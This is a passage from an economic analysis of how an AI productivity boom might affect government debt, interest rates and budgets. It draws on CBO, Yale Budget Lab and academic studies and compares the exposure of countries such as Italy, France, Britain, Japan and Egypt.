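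The increase in debt is roughly proportional to the starting debt. Without extra growth, the shock adds 13 percentage points to a debt of 50 percent of GDP, 23 points to a debt of 100 percent and 34 points to a debt of 150 percent.

The length of the wait for growth matters about as much as refinancing speed. In the original example, the debt ratio after ten years is 121 if growth starts in year three, 124 if it starts in year four, 127 in year five and 137 in year eight. The ratio without any shock is 126, so the break-even wait is between three and four years. Faster refinancing makes the break-even wait shorter.

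The interest rate does not respond to the debt in any of these cases. Dabla-Norris and Valdes find that high debt makes market rates more sensitive to fiscal news, and that US long-term forward rates have become more sensitive to projected debt in recent years. They also find that a rise in central bank rates widens deficits more when debt is high. The figure of 210 for the most indebted government is therefore probably too low.

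### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to apply the market rate to the whole debt. In the original example, charging 5 percent on all of it from the first year gives a debt ratio of 129 after five years and 163 after ten, instead of 120 and 149, which overstates the damage by about 60 percent. Using today's effective rate indefinitely makes the opposite mistake and shows no damage.

Mixing real and nominal figures can change the sign of the gap between interest and growth. The US government pays about 3.3 percent interest in nominal terms, and the economy grows by about 2 percent in real terms. Subtracting one from the other puts interest 1.3 points above growth, which would mean the government needs a primary surplus to hold its debt steady as a share of GDP. In real terms it pays 1.4 percent, which is 0.6 points below growth, so it could run a small primary deficit and still hold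 that share steady. The two estimates of the required primary balance differ by nearly 2 percent of GDP, or about $600 billion a year.

A rise in nominal rates caused by inflation affects debt differently from a rise in real rates. In the CBO figures that Brookings cites, a 0.1-point rise in interest rates raises the debt ratio by 0.8 points over ten years, but if inflation is also 0.1 points higher, the ratio falls by 0.5 points. Calculations in real terms can also go wrong. Blanchard notes that economists often subtract consumer price inflation from interest rates but adjust GDP with a different index, and the equation works only if both use the same one.

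A subtler error is to count the tax on interest twice. Some bondholders pay tax on the interest they receive, so the government's true borrowing cost is lower than the stated rate. Blanchard subtracted this tax and got an average cost of 3.8 percent since 1950. A calculation that uses this after-tax rate must also exclude the tax from revenue in the primary balance. The adjustment has become less important, because the share of US debt held by investors who pay no such tax rose from 15 percent in 1950 to 64 percent by the time he wrote.

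Finally, the example holds the primary balance fixed to isolate the effect of interest, but a boom that raised growth from 2 to 5 percent would change tax receipts, pensions and unemployment benefits. Small changes in the primary balance would alter the result. If the primary deficit narrowed by 0.9 percent of GDP from year six, the ratio after ten years would be back at 126, and if it widened by as much, the ratio would be about 135.

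### Growth of 30 percent a year

Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. Output would then double in less than three years, and existing debt would shrink quickly relative to GDP. With 30 percent growth and a real interest rate of 2 percent, a debt of 100 percent of GDP would fall to 78 percent a year later, before any new borrowing.

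If θ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, the market real rate would be about 31 percent. In the original example, with growth of 30 percent from the first year, the debt ratio would fall to about 66 after five years despite the primary deficit, because most of the debt would still pay far less than 31 percent. Once the government had refinanced all its debt, it would need a primary surplus of less than 1 percent of GDP to hold a ratio of 100 steady. With θ at 2, it would need about 24 percent of GDP, more than the US government's revenue.

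Waiting for growth on this scale would be much more dangerous. If lenders were certain that the boom was five years away, the ten-year real rate would be about 16 percent today. A government that refinanced a fifth of its debt each year at that rate would owe about 151 percent of GDP after five years. Its real interest bill in the fifth year would be about 15 percent of GDP, while US federal revenue is 17.5 percent. If the government reached the boom, five years of 30 percent growth would bring its debt down to about 115 percent of GDP.

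But lenders would not be certain of a boom. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the ten-year rate could rise by at most about 7 percentage points, no matter how fast the economy was expected to grow. That is still more than twice the shock in the original example.

Bayesian Investor's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (2025), a blog post, roughly simulates a scenario in which half of American workers lose their jobs at about the same time. Annual tax revenue drops by $700 billion, and the government spends an extra $3 trillion a year on supporting people. The economy and tax revenue then grow by 30 percent a year, spending apart from interest grows by 5 percent, and the government pays 31 percent interest on its debt. The budget reaches a surplus only after 16 years, and for several years the deficit is more than twice revenue. Bayesian Investor guesses that a debt spiral that stops the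 government from borrowing is more likely than not.

The debt equation gives a less alarming result from the same assumptions. Starting from current federal revenue and spending, the primary deficit is about 14 percent of GDP in the first year but disappears by about the fifth, because revenue grows six times as fast as spending. The debt ratio peaks at a little over 130 percent of GDP and then falls. Interest at 31 percent keeps the overall budget in deficit for another decade, but these deficits don't raise the debt ratio because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year.

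The post also accepts that interest costs might rise more slowly than growth, which could improve the budget by a couple of trillion dollars. The remaining danger is the amount of debt the government must sell. At the peak, it would owe about 30 percent of GDP a year in interest, twice its revenue, and could pay it only if lenders bought new bonds worth roughly as much as the interest every year.

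## Adding the effect of AI on taxes and spending

The examples so far kept the primary balance fixed while interest rates and growth changed. A boom would also improve the primary balance, because tax receipts grow with the economy and much public spending does not.

The US federal government collects about 17.5 percent of GDP and spends about 20.1 percent on everything except interest. If the economy turned out 10 percent larger than planned and tax rates didn't change, revenue would also grow by 10 percent and stay at 17.5 percent of GDP. If half of the spending grew with the economy and the other half stayed the same in dollars, spending would fall to 19.2 percent of GDP. The primary deficit would then shrink from 2.6 percent of GDP to 1.7 percent without any tax increases or programme cuts. Economists have modelled this effect most fully for the United States.

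### A tenth of a point of extra growth

CBO publishes rules of thumb for how the budget would change if one number in its economic forecast were wrong by 0.1 percentage points every year. One rule covers growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. CBO (2024) estimated the effect of slower TFP growth and considers the effect of faster growth about equal and opposite. The table shows the effect of faster growth starting in January 2024, in billions of dollars.

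| | 2024 | 2026 | 2029 | 2034 | Total, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 5 | 14 | 41 | 111 | 524 |
| Extra benefit spending | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 38 |
| Extra interest | 6 | 10 | 16 | 31 | 182 |
| Fall in the deficit | −1 | 4 | 23 | 71 | 304 |

By 2034, GDP is 1.4 percent larger and the ten-year yield is 0.1 percentage points higher, an increase equal to the rise in productivity growth. Over ten years, extra interest uses up about a third of the extra revenue, but the budget still improves.

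In the first two years, however, the deficit is slightly larger, by about $1 billion a year. CBO projects that interest rates rise almost at once, while incomes take years to build up. These amounts are trivial, but a larger boom that took longer to raise incomes would add more to early deficits.

The effects are modest compared with the deficits. In *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), CBO tested four 0.1-point changes, none of which moves ten-year deficits by more than $379 billion, out of a projected $24.4 trillion. The productivity rule also works only for small changes. In 2024, CBO found that it could scale the rule no further than half a point of extra growth a year, which would cut ten-year deficits by about $1.5 trillion.

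### Half a point for thirty years

In the half-point scenario of Dynan and colleagues, federal debt reaches 136 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of the 175 percent that CBO projects. They attribute 30 points of the 39-point difference to lower spending relative to GDP, only 2 to higher revenue relative to GDP, and the other 7 to the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt.

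Revenue contributes so little because it mostly keeps pace with GDP. It grows slightly faster because the income thresholds for higher tax rates rise only with prices, so people cross them as they get richer. After thirty years, this adds 0.14 percent of GDP to annual revenue. *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a simulation for the German state bank KfW, cites progressive taxes and spending that depends on the population's age as reasons why AI growth could greatly improve the US debt position. In Dynan and colleagues' figures, spending matters about fifteen times as much as taxes.

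Programmes lag behind GDP for different reasons. Social Security, the public pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on past wages but then raises it only with prices. For Medicare, the health programme for older people, CBO assumes faster growth has no effect on spending for the first ten years. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, loses some recipients as poverty falls. Congress sets defence, research and transport budgets every year, and Dynan and her co-authors assume these follow inflation for a decade and then gradually return to growing with GDP. These budgets would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

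Economists disagree about how far Social Security spending would lag behind GDP if growth sped up. In Hargreaves Lansdown's *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, the economist Kent Smetters argues that faster growth would do little to curb the programme, which makes up a fifth of federal spending, because benefits follow average wages. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, estimates that within ten years, each extra 1 percent of GDP adds only 0.25 percent to Social Security spending, because most recipients retired before wages rose. By year thirty, after a new generation has retired on higher wages, it adds 0.81 percent. Smetters is therefore mostly right about the long run, but in the first decade faster growth would reduce Social Security spending as a share of GDP.

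Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let the rest of the saving happen. Over the past six decades, neither federal revenue nor the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year has shown a trend relative to GDP, so politicians have let these programmes grow as the country got richer. Smetters adds that the government would have to pay its own workers more if private wages rose. If Congress raised spending enough to cancel all 30 points, debt would be only about 9 points lower than without AI. Tax cuts, such as those that followed the boom of the 1990s, could also use up the gain.

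### How far rates could rise before the gain disappeared

CBO assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth, which is close to setting θ = 1 in the formula for interest rates. Dynan and her co-authors also ran the half-point scenario with no rise in rates, and debt fell by a further 12 percentage points of GDP, or 51 in all.

Scaling up the 12-point effect of a half-point rise in rates suggests that rates would have to rise about two percentage points to offset those 51 points. CBO's separate estimate that one extra point on rates for thirty years adds 47 points to debt suggests just over one. So the US budget gains from a half-point rise in growth unless rates rise at least twice as much as growth does. That would be well above the half-point response that Chow and colleagues found across countries.

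If spending keeps pace with GDP, only about 21 points of the 51-point margin remain, and a rise in interest rates of half to one percentage point would use them up. CBO already expects a rise of half a point. Most of the budget's protection against higher rates therefore depends on Congress letting pensions and public services fall behind private incomes for thirty years.

If growth is slower than expected, lower interest rates do not make up for it. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, based on its 2023 projections, puts debt in 2053 at 181 percent of GDP in the main projection, 137 percent if productivity grows half a percentage point faster, and 228 percent if it grows half a point slower. In a later version of the slow case, interest rates were half a point lower and debt still reached 211 percent of GDP in 2054, according to the American Action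 Forum, a think tank.

### When the gains go to owners

Dynan and colleagues also modelled booms that share out the extra income less evenly. The table gives federal debt after thirty years.

| What AI does | Extra TFP growth (points a year) | Fall in debt compared with CBO's projection (points of GDP) | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all incomes in proportion | 0.5 | 39 | 136 |
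| Raises only the incomes of the richest fifth | 0.5 | 49 | 126 |
| The same, and 2 percent of workers lose their place | 0.5 | 49 | 126 |
| Raises only the capital income of the richest fifth, and 6 percent of workers lose their place | 1.0 | 49 | 126 |
| The same, but the richest fifth gain through wages as well | 1.0 | 94 | 81 |

More inequality improves the federal budget in this model because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The government also spends a little more on Medicaid, because fewer people earn too much to qualify, but the extra tax revenue exceeds the extra spending.

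The job losses in the third row have no separate effect on debt because Dynan and her co-authors assume that the people who keep their jobs make up the lost output, perhaps by working longer hours, and leave out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim. They say that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP. About 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs the United States lost to Chinese competition between 2000 and 2007.

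In the fourth row the economy is 35 percent larger after thirty years, but debt falls no further than it does with half the extra growth. Owners of capital receive all the gains, and the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues build up the tax rate in steps:

1. New investments that only just cover their cost of funds face a rate of about 10 percent, because the tax code treats new equipment generously.
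2. Larger profits, and profits from existing assets, face the 21 percent corporate tax and then about 9 percent on the shareholder's gain, or 28 percent combined.
3. Half of AI's capital income falls into each group, which gives an average of 19 percent.
4. An allowance for tax evasion lowers this to 15 percent.

The allowance for evasion is a guess, and it has a large effect on the estimate. By simple scaling, a rate of 19 percent would cut debt by about 65 points instead of 49.

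The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reached a similar result for the near term. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports its July finding that an AI boom would bring only limited benefits for the budget under current tax policy. According to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*, the Budget Lab estimates that the boost to revenue by 2030 could be about half as large if more of the income goes to capital. Dynan and her co-authors also find that about half of the gain is lost, over a much longer period and with their own tax rates. The similarity makes the rough size of the loss fairly credible, though both estimates would change if Congress taxed capital differently.

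The US tax system depends heavily on wages. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts payroll taxes, which fall on wages, at 5.7 percent of GDP in 2026. It puts corporate income tax at 1.3 percent and projects a fall to 1.2 percent by 2036. Individual income tax, at 8.6 percent, comes from both wages and investments.

These estimates concern new income. If existing wages turned into profits, as in the earlier example of a falling wage share, revenue could fall. At tax rates of about 26 percent on wages and 15 percent on profits, a shift of 10 percent of GDP from wages to profits would cost the US government about 1.1 percent of GDP a year. Dynan and colleagues leave out this loss because displaced workers may be low-paid and owe little income tax. Payroll taxes come to roughly 15 percent of a low-paid worker's wages, about the same as the rate the paper uses for capital, so the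 omission is reasonable if AI replaces mainly low-paid workers, but less so if it replaces lawyers and programmers.

### The cost of supporting displaced workers

In May, the Budget Lab at Yale modelled labour productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, the median forecast in a survey of economists. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt levels off relative to GDP only in the most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

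*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) describes how the Budget Lab then accounted for the cost of supporting displaced workers. In the generous version, the government spends $42,400 a year on each displaced worker, the same as it spends on a retiree. In the cheaper version, it spends $5,500, the current amount per unemployed worker. In both versions, debt is lower than it would be without AI but still rises as a share of GDP. Martha Gimbel, the Budget Lab's head, thinks AI is unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree".

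Multiplying these amounts by the number of displaced workers gives the yearly cost. The percentages are of this year's GDP.

| Displaced workers | At $5,500 each | At $42,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $17 billion (0.05%) | $127 billion (0.4%) |
| 6 million | $33 billion (0.1%) | $254 billion (0.8%) |
| 10 million | $55 billion (0.2%) | $424 billion (1.3%) |

The figures of 3 million and 10 million people roughly match the job-loss scenarios of Dynan and colleagues. Under CBO's 2024 rule of thumb, an extra half-point of productivity growth would lower the deficit by about $355 billion in the tenth year. Supporting 3 million people would use a bit over a third of that at the generous rate and about 5 percent at the cheaper rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending today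 apart from defence and interest.

A government could choose the cheaper support and keep most of the gain. But $5,500 a year would leave a former office worker in poverty, and voters who had lost their careers would press for more.

### Five costs that come with an AI boom

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled a much larger shock over ten years. They compared a broad productivity boom with one that disrupts jobs, one that mainly improves health, and one that does all of these together. A once-in-a-generation boom of the ordinary kind would cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion in 2036. An AI boom, however, could lose more than half of this through five channels:

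- People live longer, which could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036 and raise spending on pensions and health care.
- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- About 6 million people leave the labour force, so they pay less tax and claim more benefits.
- Higher interest rates add around $60 billion to the cost of servicing the debt by 2036.
- An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

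The $60 billion interest cost looks low. Under CBO's 2024 rule, a 0.1-point rise in all interest rates costs about $50 billion in the tenth year, and federal debt will be larger in 2036. So $60 billion is roughly the yearly cost of a rise of only 0.1 points. If it is a total over the decade, the rise is smaller still. CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does, and a boom of this size would need far more than a tenth of a point of extra growth. A full-point rise in rates would cost around $600 billion a year by 2036, which is 1.3 percent of GDP and more than a quarter of the $2.2 trillion.

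Most of the other costs are also fairly small. Spending $42,400 on each of 3 million extra retirees would cost about $127 billion a year. Losing 6 million workers, about 3.5 percent of the labour force, would cost roughly $115 billion by CBO's rule, before any extra benefits. Adding generous support for those workers, the interest and an average year of the extra defence spending brings the total to about $590 billion, a little over half of the $1.1 trillion or more that Harris and his co-authors expect the boom to lose. Unless their estimates of these costs are much higher, the rest has to come from the shift of income towards capital. The tax treatment of profits is therefore probably the most important thing for an assessor to check.

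Getting $2.2 trillion from CBO's rule would take nearly 3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, far outside the range where CBO considers the rule reliable. Harris and colleagues must therefore assume either a very strong boom or a budget that responds more than CBO expects. The budget did respond strongly in the 1990s. Bove reports that federal revenue rose by 2.2 percent of GDP, with capital gains taxes the biggest source. These taxes can also raise money before output grows, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. That would help a government while it waits for growth, but only as long as prices stay high and owners sell their shares.

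AI's effects on health could raise or lower the deficit. A treatment that keeps more people alive into their nineties raises public spending, while software that halves hospital paperwork lowers it. In an earlier study, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2024) estimated how AI would affect death rates and the price of and demand for health care. They found that by 2044 the annual deficit could be larger by 1.63 percent of GDP or smaller by 0.82 percent of GDP.

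### What faster growth does to the value of debt

Lustig, Kung and Paron treat government debt as a claim on all future primary surpluses. Surpluses further in the future are worth less today, and higher interest rates lower the value of all future surpluses. Faster growth raises surpluses because it increases revenue but mostly leaves spending unchanged. In the CBO figures they use, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of revenue lost when growth slows.

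They calculate that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year makes US debt worth $1.3 trillion more with real interest rates rising in step with growth in the long run, and $2.5 trillion more with rates unchanged. For half a point of extra growth, the gains are $6.5 trillion and $13.3 trillion. The rise in rates therefore cuts the gain by about half in both cases. With half a point of extra growth, the debt ratio settles near 124 percent by 2055 instead of reaching 172 percent.

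Nearly all of this gain comes in the first thirty years. The primary deficits expected over that period have a present value of $12.5 trillion, which falls to $11.2 trillion with the extra growth. The market value of the debt, $32.1 trillion, depends entirely on surpluses after 2055. The three economists set those surpluses at whatever level makes the total present value equal today's market price, rather than forecasting them. Their result is therefore evidence about how much growth matters to bondholders, but not about whether the United States can repay.

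In most of the post, a 1 percent rise in GDP raises revenue by 1.07 percent, but the discussion of risks uses 1.53 percent. The lower figure fits CBO's numbers better. In the half-point scenario of Dynan and colleagues, GDP is 16 percent larger after thirty years and revenue as a share of GDP is 0.14 percentage points higher, which implies that revenue rises about 1.05 percent for each 1 percent rise in GDP. If it rose 1.53 percent, the share would be about 1.5 percentage points higher.

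The post also gives two figures for the fall in yields that 0.1 points of extra growth would cause, 70 basis points and 101. An increase of $1.3 trillion is about 4 percent of the debt's value. A fall of 70 basis points would produce that increase if the average bond's price rises 5.8 percent for each point that yields fall, and a fall of 101 would produce it if the price rises 4 percent. The post does not explain the gap, but different assumptions about the length of the debt could account for it.

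Either figure would weaken the case that AI growth raises the cost of government borrowing. Growth pushes up the risk-free real rate, but investors would want so much less compensation for inflation and fiscal risk that nominal yields would fall. The evidence offered is that ten-year bond yields fell around AI releases, by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. These falls are genuine but small, so a budget forecaster can use the idea that growth makes debt safer without counting on yields falling by close to 70 basis points.

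### Rates that rise before growth

These studies have interest rates and growth rising at the same time, or nearly so, and therefore don't cover a period when rates have risen but growth has not. A Barclays economist quoted in the Hargreaves Lansdown article warned that if a recession struck, the AI boom "may not come quick enough before the market gets nervous".

An AI boom that is beneficial over thirty years can still worsen the budget in its first ten if interest rates rise before productivity growth does. CBO's 2024 rules of thumb give a rough idea of the cost. If productivity growth and interest rates both rise by half a percentage point at the start, ten-year deficits fall by about $1.5 trillion. If rates rise at the start but the extra growth begins only in year six, deficits end up about $1.2 trillion larger, because higher rates cost about $1.6 trillion over the ten years and the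 late growth brings in less than $0.5 trillion. CBO cautions that its rules are inaccurate when the change in growth varies a lot from year to year, so only the direction and rough size of these estimates are reliable.

A stronger boom makes up for the wait more quickly. In the earlier example of a five-year wait for 5 percent growth, with a fixed primary deficit, debt reached 130 percent of GDP after ten years, compared with 126 percent without a boom. If the government has American levels of revenue and spending, debt reaches 126 percent when half of its non-interest spending does not respond to the boom, and 122 percent when none of it responds. After five years, though, debt is 120 percent of GDP however spending responds, compared with 113 percent without a boom, because there is still no extra growth to tax. The budget effect therefore shortens the recovery but does not help a government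 that loses its lenders in year four.

These studies also stop well short of transformative AI. In the fastest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the economy grows about one percentage point a year faster than CBO expects, which is still less than 3 percent a year. With 10 percent growth, the economy would be 46 percent larger after five years than with 2 percent growth. If spending did not respond to the faster growth, the US primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP would become a surplus of 3.7 percent. But growth that fast would probably come from machines doing most of the work, and the government might then be paying everyone a basic income. At $15,000 a person, the payments would cost nearly 10 percent of the larger GDP and turn the surplus into a primary deficit of about 6 percent.

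## Assessing countries that face higher rates without faster growth

The budget gains in the American studies come from American growth. Governments elsewhere may pay the higher interest rates that accompany that growth while their own economies gain much less, because capital moves across borders far more easily than productivity does.

Suppose a Dutch pension fund holds Italian bonds that pay 1.5 percent after inflation, and American bonds start to pay 2.5 percent. The fund sells some of its Italian bonds and buys American ones. Other investors do the same, so the price of Italian bonds falls and their yield rises, although nothing has changed in Italy. Growth does not spread between countries this way, since it depends mostly on a country's own firms, workers and laws.

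Real rates still differ between countries. If the fund expects the dollar to lose purchasing power against the euro at half a percent a year, it will accept a real yield half a percentage point lower on the Italian bond. Investors also demand higher yields from governments that might default. But the IMF estimates that most of a rise in US yields caused by US borrowing passes through to other countries, which suggests that these differences give them little protection.

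AI already contributes a little to the rates that Europe pays. *How AI giants could raise the cost of borrowing in Europe* (Martin, 2026) describes American technology firms competing with European governments by selling billions in AI bonds. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list higher expected growth from AI among the forces raising yields in advanced economies, though they treat public debt as central. *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (Eichengreen, 2026) calls data-centre investment a major contributor to the rise in American rates. If ING's estimate that AI has added 0.2 percentage points to American rates is about right, it has so far added less than that in Europe.

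### The supply of assets and the demand for them

*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025), presented that August at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, provides a framework for long-run real rates that suits this problem better than the household formula. Somebody has to own every asset, so the long-run rate is the one at which the supply of assets equals the demand for them. Supply consists of government bonds, physical capital and the present value of companies' future profits, and demand is the wealth that households and foreigners want to hold.

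A higher rate raises demand, because saving pays better. It lowers supply, because future profits are worth less today and fewer machines are worth building. If the supply of assets grows and nothing else changes, the rate has to rise until people are willing to hold the extra assets. In symbols,

change in the rate = (proportional rise in supply − proportional rise in demand) / (20.1 + 7.6)

The two numbers in the denominator measure how strongly asset supply and demand respond to the interest rate. Assets in the United States were worth 637 percent of GDP in 2024. If the supply of assets grew by 1 percent, or about 6 percent of GDP, the rate would rise by roughly 0.04 percentage points.

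Between 1950 and 2024, the demand for American assets grew by 390 percent of GDP at unchanged interest rates, and the supply by only 30 percent. The average real return on all assets fell by about two points, to 4.2 percent. Auclert and colleagues estimate how much each cause contributed:

| Cause | Effect on the US real rate, 1950–2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ageing and slower population growth | −1.55 |
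| Slower productivity growth | −1.25 |
| More unequal incomes | −0.92 |
| Foreign purchases of American assets | −0.71 |
| Higher profit margins and a lower labour share | +1.48 |
| More generous Social Security | +0.54 |
| Higher risk premium on private assets | +0.31 |
| Government debt | +0.16 |

The known causes explain about three-quarters of the growth in demand. The framework compares long-run states, so it can't show how fast rates would move. It also covers only the United States and takes foreign demand as given.

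### An AI boom in this framework

New data centres add to the stock of capital, and higher expected profits raise the value of companies. If these together increase the supply of American assets by 50 percent of GDP, the formula implies that the interest rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points. A two-point rise from asset supply alone would require new assets worth about three-quarters of everything Americans and foreigners now hold in the country, so a building boom is unlikely to cause one by itself.

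Faster growth has a larger effect because it both raises the supply of assets and lowers demand for them relative to GDP. Supply rises because future profits become more valuable. Demand falls because young workers become richer relative to retirees, who own more wealth for their income. On Auclert and colleagues' figures, one extra point of productivity growth lowers household demand by about 14 percent, which raises the interest rate by half a point. In the history they study, the increase in supply added nearly as much again, for a total of about one point. The household formula also gives one point when θ is 1.

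That figure assumes that each generation starts out richer than the last but no one's pay grows faster during their career. If people expect their own pay to grow faster, they save less now, and the effect on demand could be more than four times as large. An AI boom that arrived in the middle of people's careers would be closer to this second case.

Ageing and the lasting effects of past inequality would lower the American rate by about 1.2 points by 2100, but that would take 75 years, while AI's effects might take ten. A boom that made pay more unequal would also lower rates, because the rich save more. A boom that moved income from wages to profits would raise them, because investors would have more profits to own and workers would have less pay to save from. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, workers who lose out to AI push the safe rate down.

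Auclert and his co-authors find that faster growth helps the US budget overall. It raises interest rates, which makes a very high debt harder to sustain, but GDP also grows faster and pension costs shrink relative to it. A country that faces higher rates without faster growth gets neither benefit.

### Garicano's argument about Europe

The economist Luis Garicano applied the framework to Europe in the newsletter Silicon Continent. According to the August version of the paper, slower productivity growth had lowered the American rate by 1.18 points since 1950. Garicano argues that if AI reversed the slowdown, the rate would rise by the same amount, and integrated capital markets would raise European rates too. If European firms adopted AI slowly, Europe would have higher rates without faster growth, or "r without g". For each point that rates rise, he calculates, France would need permanent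 spending cuts or tax rises of about 1 percent of GDP, and Italy about 1.3 percent.

He expects slow adoption because Europe was slow to take up computers. Industries that used them heavily had to move workers around and close old departments. Strict employment protection made that expensive, so firms in the countries with the strictest rules specialised in businesses that changed less. The cost of failure also discouraged investors from backing new technology companies.

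The logic holds, but the 1.18 points are probably too high for a boom confined to the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. If savings move freely between countries, savers everywhere hold the extra American assets, and the world rate rises by roughly a quarter of 1.18 points, or 0.3 points. If the whole world except the European Union adopted AI quickly, the rise would be about 1 point. These rough estimates assume that savers in other countries respond as Americans do. They don't conflict with the IMF's estimate, which measures how closely other yields follow American ones, not how far American yields rise. So the argument is strongest if Europe is nearly alone in adopting AI slowly.

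In the table, inequality lowered the rate by 0.92 points, about three-quarters as much as the productivity slowdown. Garicano treats it as a second-order effect, but it could offset a good part of the rise in rates if AI made pay much more unequal. If safe rates fell during the boom, a lagging country's rates would fall too, and it would benefit.

### Two points on a debt of 140 percent

Suppose a country owes 140 percent of GDP, a little more than Italy. It pays a real interest rate of 1 percent on its debt, its economy grows by 1 percent a year, and its primary budget is balanced, so its debt ratio is steady. It refinances a seventh of its debt each year. Then faster growth abroad raises the real rate on its new bonds to 3 percent.

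Once the country has refinanced all its debt, it needs a primary surplus of 140 × 0.02 / 1.01, or about 2.8 percent of GDP, to hold the ratio at 140. It has some time to reach that surplus because the debt is refinanced gradually. In the first year the effective rate rises by only 0.29 points and the extra interest is 0.4 percent of GDP. The extra interest reaches 1.5 percent of GDP by the fifth year and about 2.4 percent by the tenth. The next table shows the debt ratio if the government does nothing.

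| Extra growth in this country | Debt ratio after five years | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 155 |
| One point a year from year six | 145 | 148 |
| One point a year at once | 138 | 141 |

The last row matters most for the argument about Europe. If a two-point rise in rates comes from two points of extra growth in the leading economies, a country that immediately gets half of that growth has almost the same debt ratio ten years later. It eventually needs a surplus of about 1.4 percent of GDP, but that is half the adjustment it would need without the extra growth, and it has ten years to make it. The calculation also leaves out the extra growth's effect on taxes and spending. Garicano's worst case therefore requires Europe to get almost none of the growth, or to get it late.

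### How growth crosses borders

Europe could share in an American boom without adopting AI itself, through what it owns abroad and what it buys there.

Euronews' *Why is European money financing the American AI boom?* (2026) concerns the savings that Europeans put into American AI. Such investments protect households much better than they protect the treasury. Suppose a country's households hold foreign shares worth 40 percent of GDP, and a boom raises their price by half, a gain of 20 percent of GDP. A 25 percent tax on the whole gain would raise 5 percent of GDP once. The extra interest in the example reaches 2.8 percent of GDP every year, so the tax would pay for less than two years of it. In practice the government would collect less, because pension funds often pay no such tax and other owners can put off selling.

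Cheaper imported services may help more. If a country spends 3 percent of GDP on imported services and AI halves their price, it saves 1.5 percent of GDP a year. A government that takes 40 percent of income in tax would collect about 0.6 percent of GDP, enough to cover a half-point rise in the interest rate on a debt as large as France's relative to GDP. But this works only if competition forces the AI companies to cut their prices. Cheaper services would also take customers from the country's own exporters of software and consulting.

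The largest gains would come from using AI domestically, and there is a good case that it will spread faster than computers did. A firm in Naples can buy access to the same model as a firm in New York, often on the day of release, without building a factory. But European firms could also buy the same computers as American ones in the 1990s. Garicano argues that they fell behind in reorganising work around them, and buying access to AI doesn't change the law on dismissals. AI that does whole tasks may need less reorganisation, but a firm that can't reduce or redeploy its staff will save little money by using it.

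The estimates fall between these positions. OECD research reported by Hargreaves Lansdown finds that AI could raise productivity as much in Britain as in the United States, but half as much in Italy and Japan, where fewer firms adopt it and the industries that could benefit are smaller. Half the growth is roughly the case in the last row of the table above. If rates rise by only half a point for each point of growth, as Chow and colleagues found across countries, Italy's growth would rise as much as its interest rate, and the gap between them wouldn't change.

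Even so, the OECD doesn't expect AI to solve the debt problems of indebted governments. It projects that debt across its member countries will rise from about 110 percent of output to 150 percent in 2036. Filiz Unsal, a senior economist there, said an AI productivity surge would lower the 2036 figure by 10 points, a quarter of the expected increase, if it also raised employment. The rating agency S&P assumes AI will have no major effect on public finances before the end of the decade.

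### Five countries compared

In the next table, the debt ratios for the first four countries are the IMF's April projections, and the maturities are rounded. The fifth column uses the worked example's method to calculate each country's extra interest in the fifth year after a two-point rise in real rates, assuming the government refinances an equal share of its debt each year.

| Country | Gross debt, 2026 (% of GDP) | Average maturity (years) | Currency of the debt | Extra interest in year five (% of GDP) | Productivity gain from AI (OECD) |
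|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 138 | 7 | Euro | 1.5 | Half the American gain |
| France | 118 | 8.5 | Euro | 1.1 | No figure |
| Britain | 104 | 14 | Pound | 0.6 | Same as the American gain |
| Japan | 204 | 9.5 | Yen | 1.7 | Half the American gain |
| Egypt | 85 | 3.6 | Egyptian pound, with a large minority in foreign currency | 1.4 | No figure |

Britain is the least exposed of the five. Its long-term bonds delay the extra interest, and it is the only country in the table whose expected gain matches that of the United States.

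Italy is in the hardest position among the rich countries because it has a large debt, about half the gain and no currency of its own, though it starts with a primary surplus. France has less debt but runs a primary deficit, so the extra interest would come on top of cuts or tax rises it has yet to make. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, warned in September that higher yields would affect Europe gradually and weigh most on member states with high debt, according to The Brussels Times' *EU braces for slower growth amid rising debt concerns and climate shocks* (2026).

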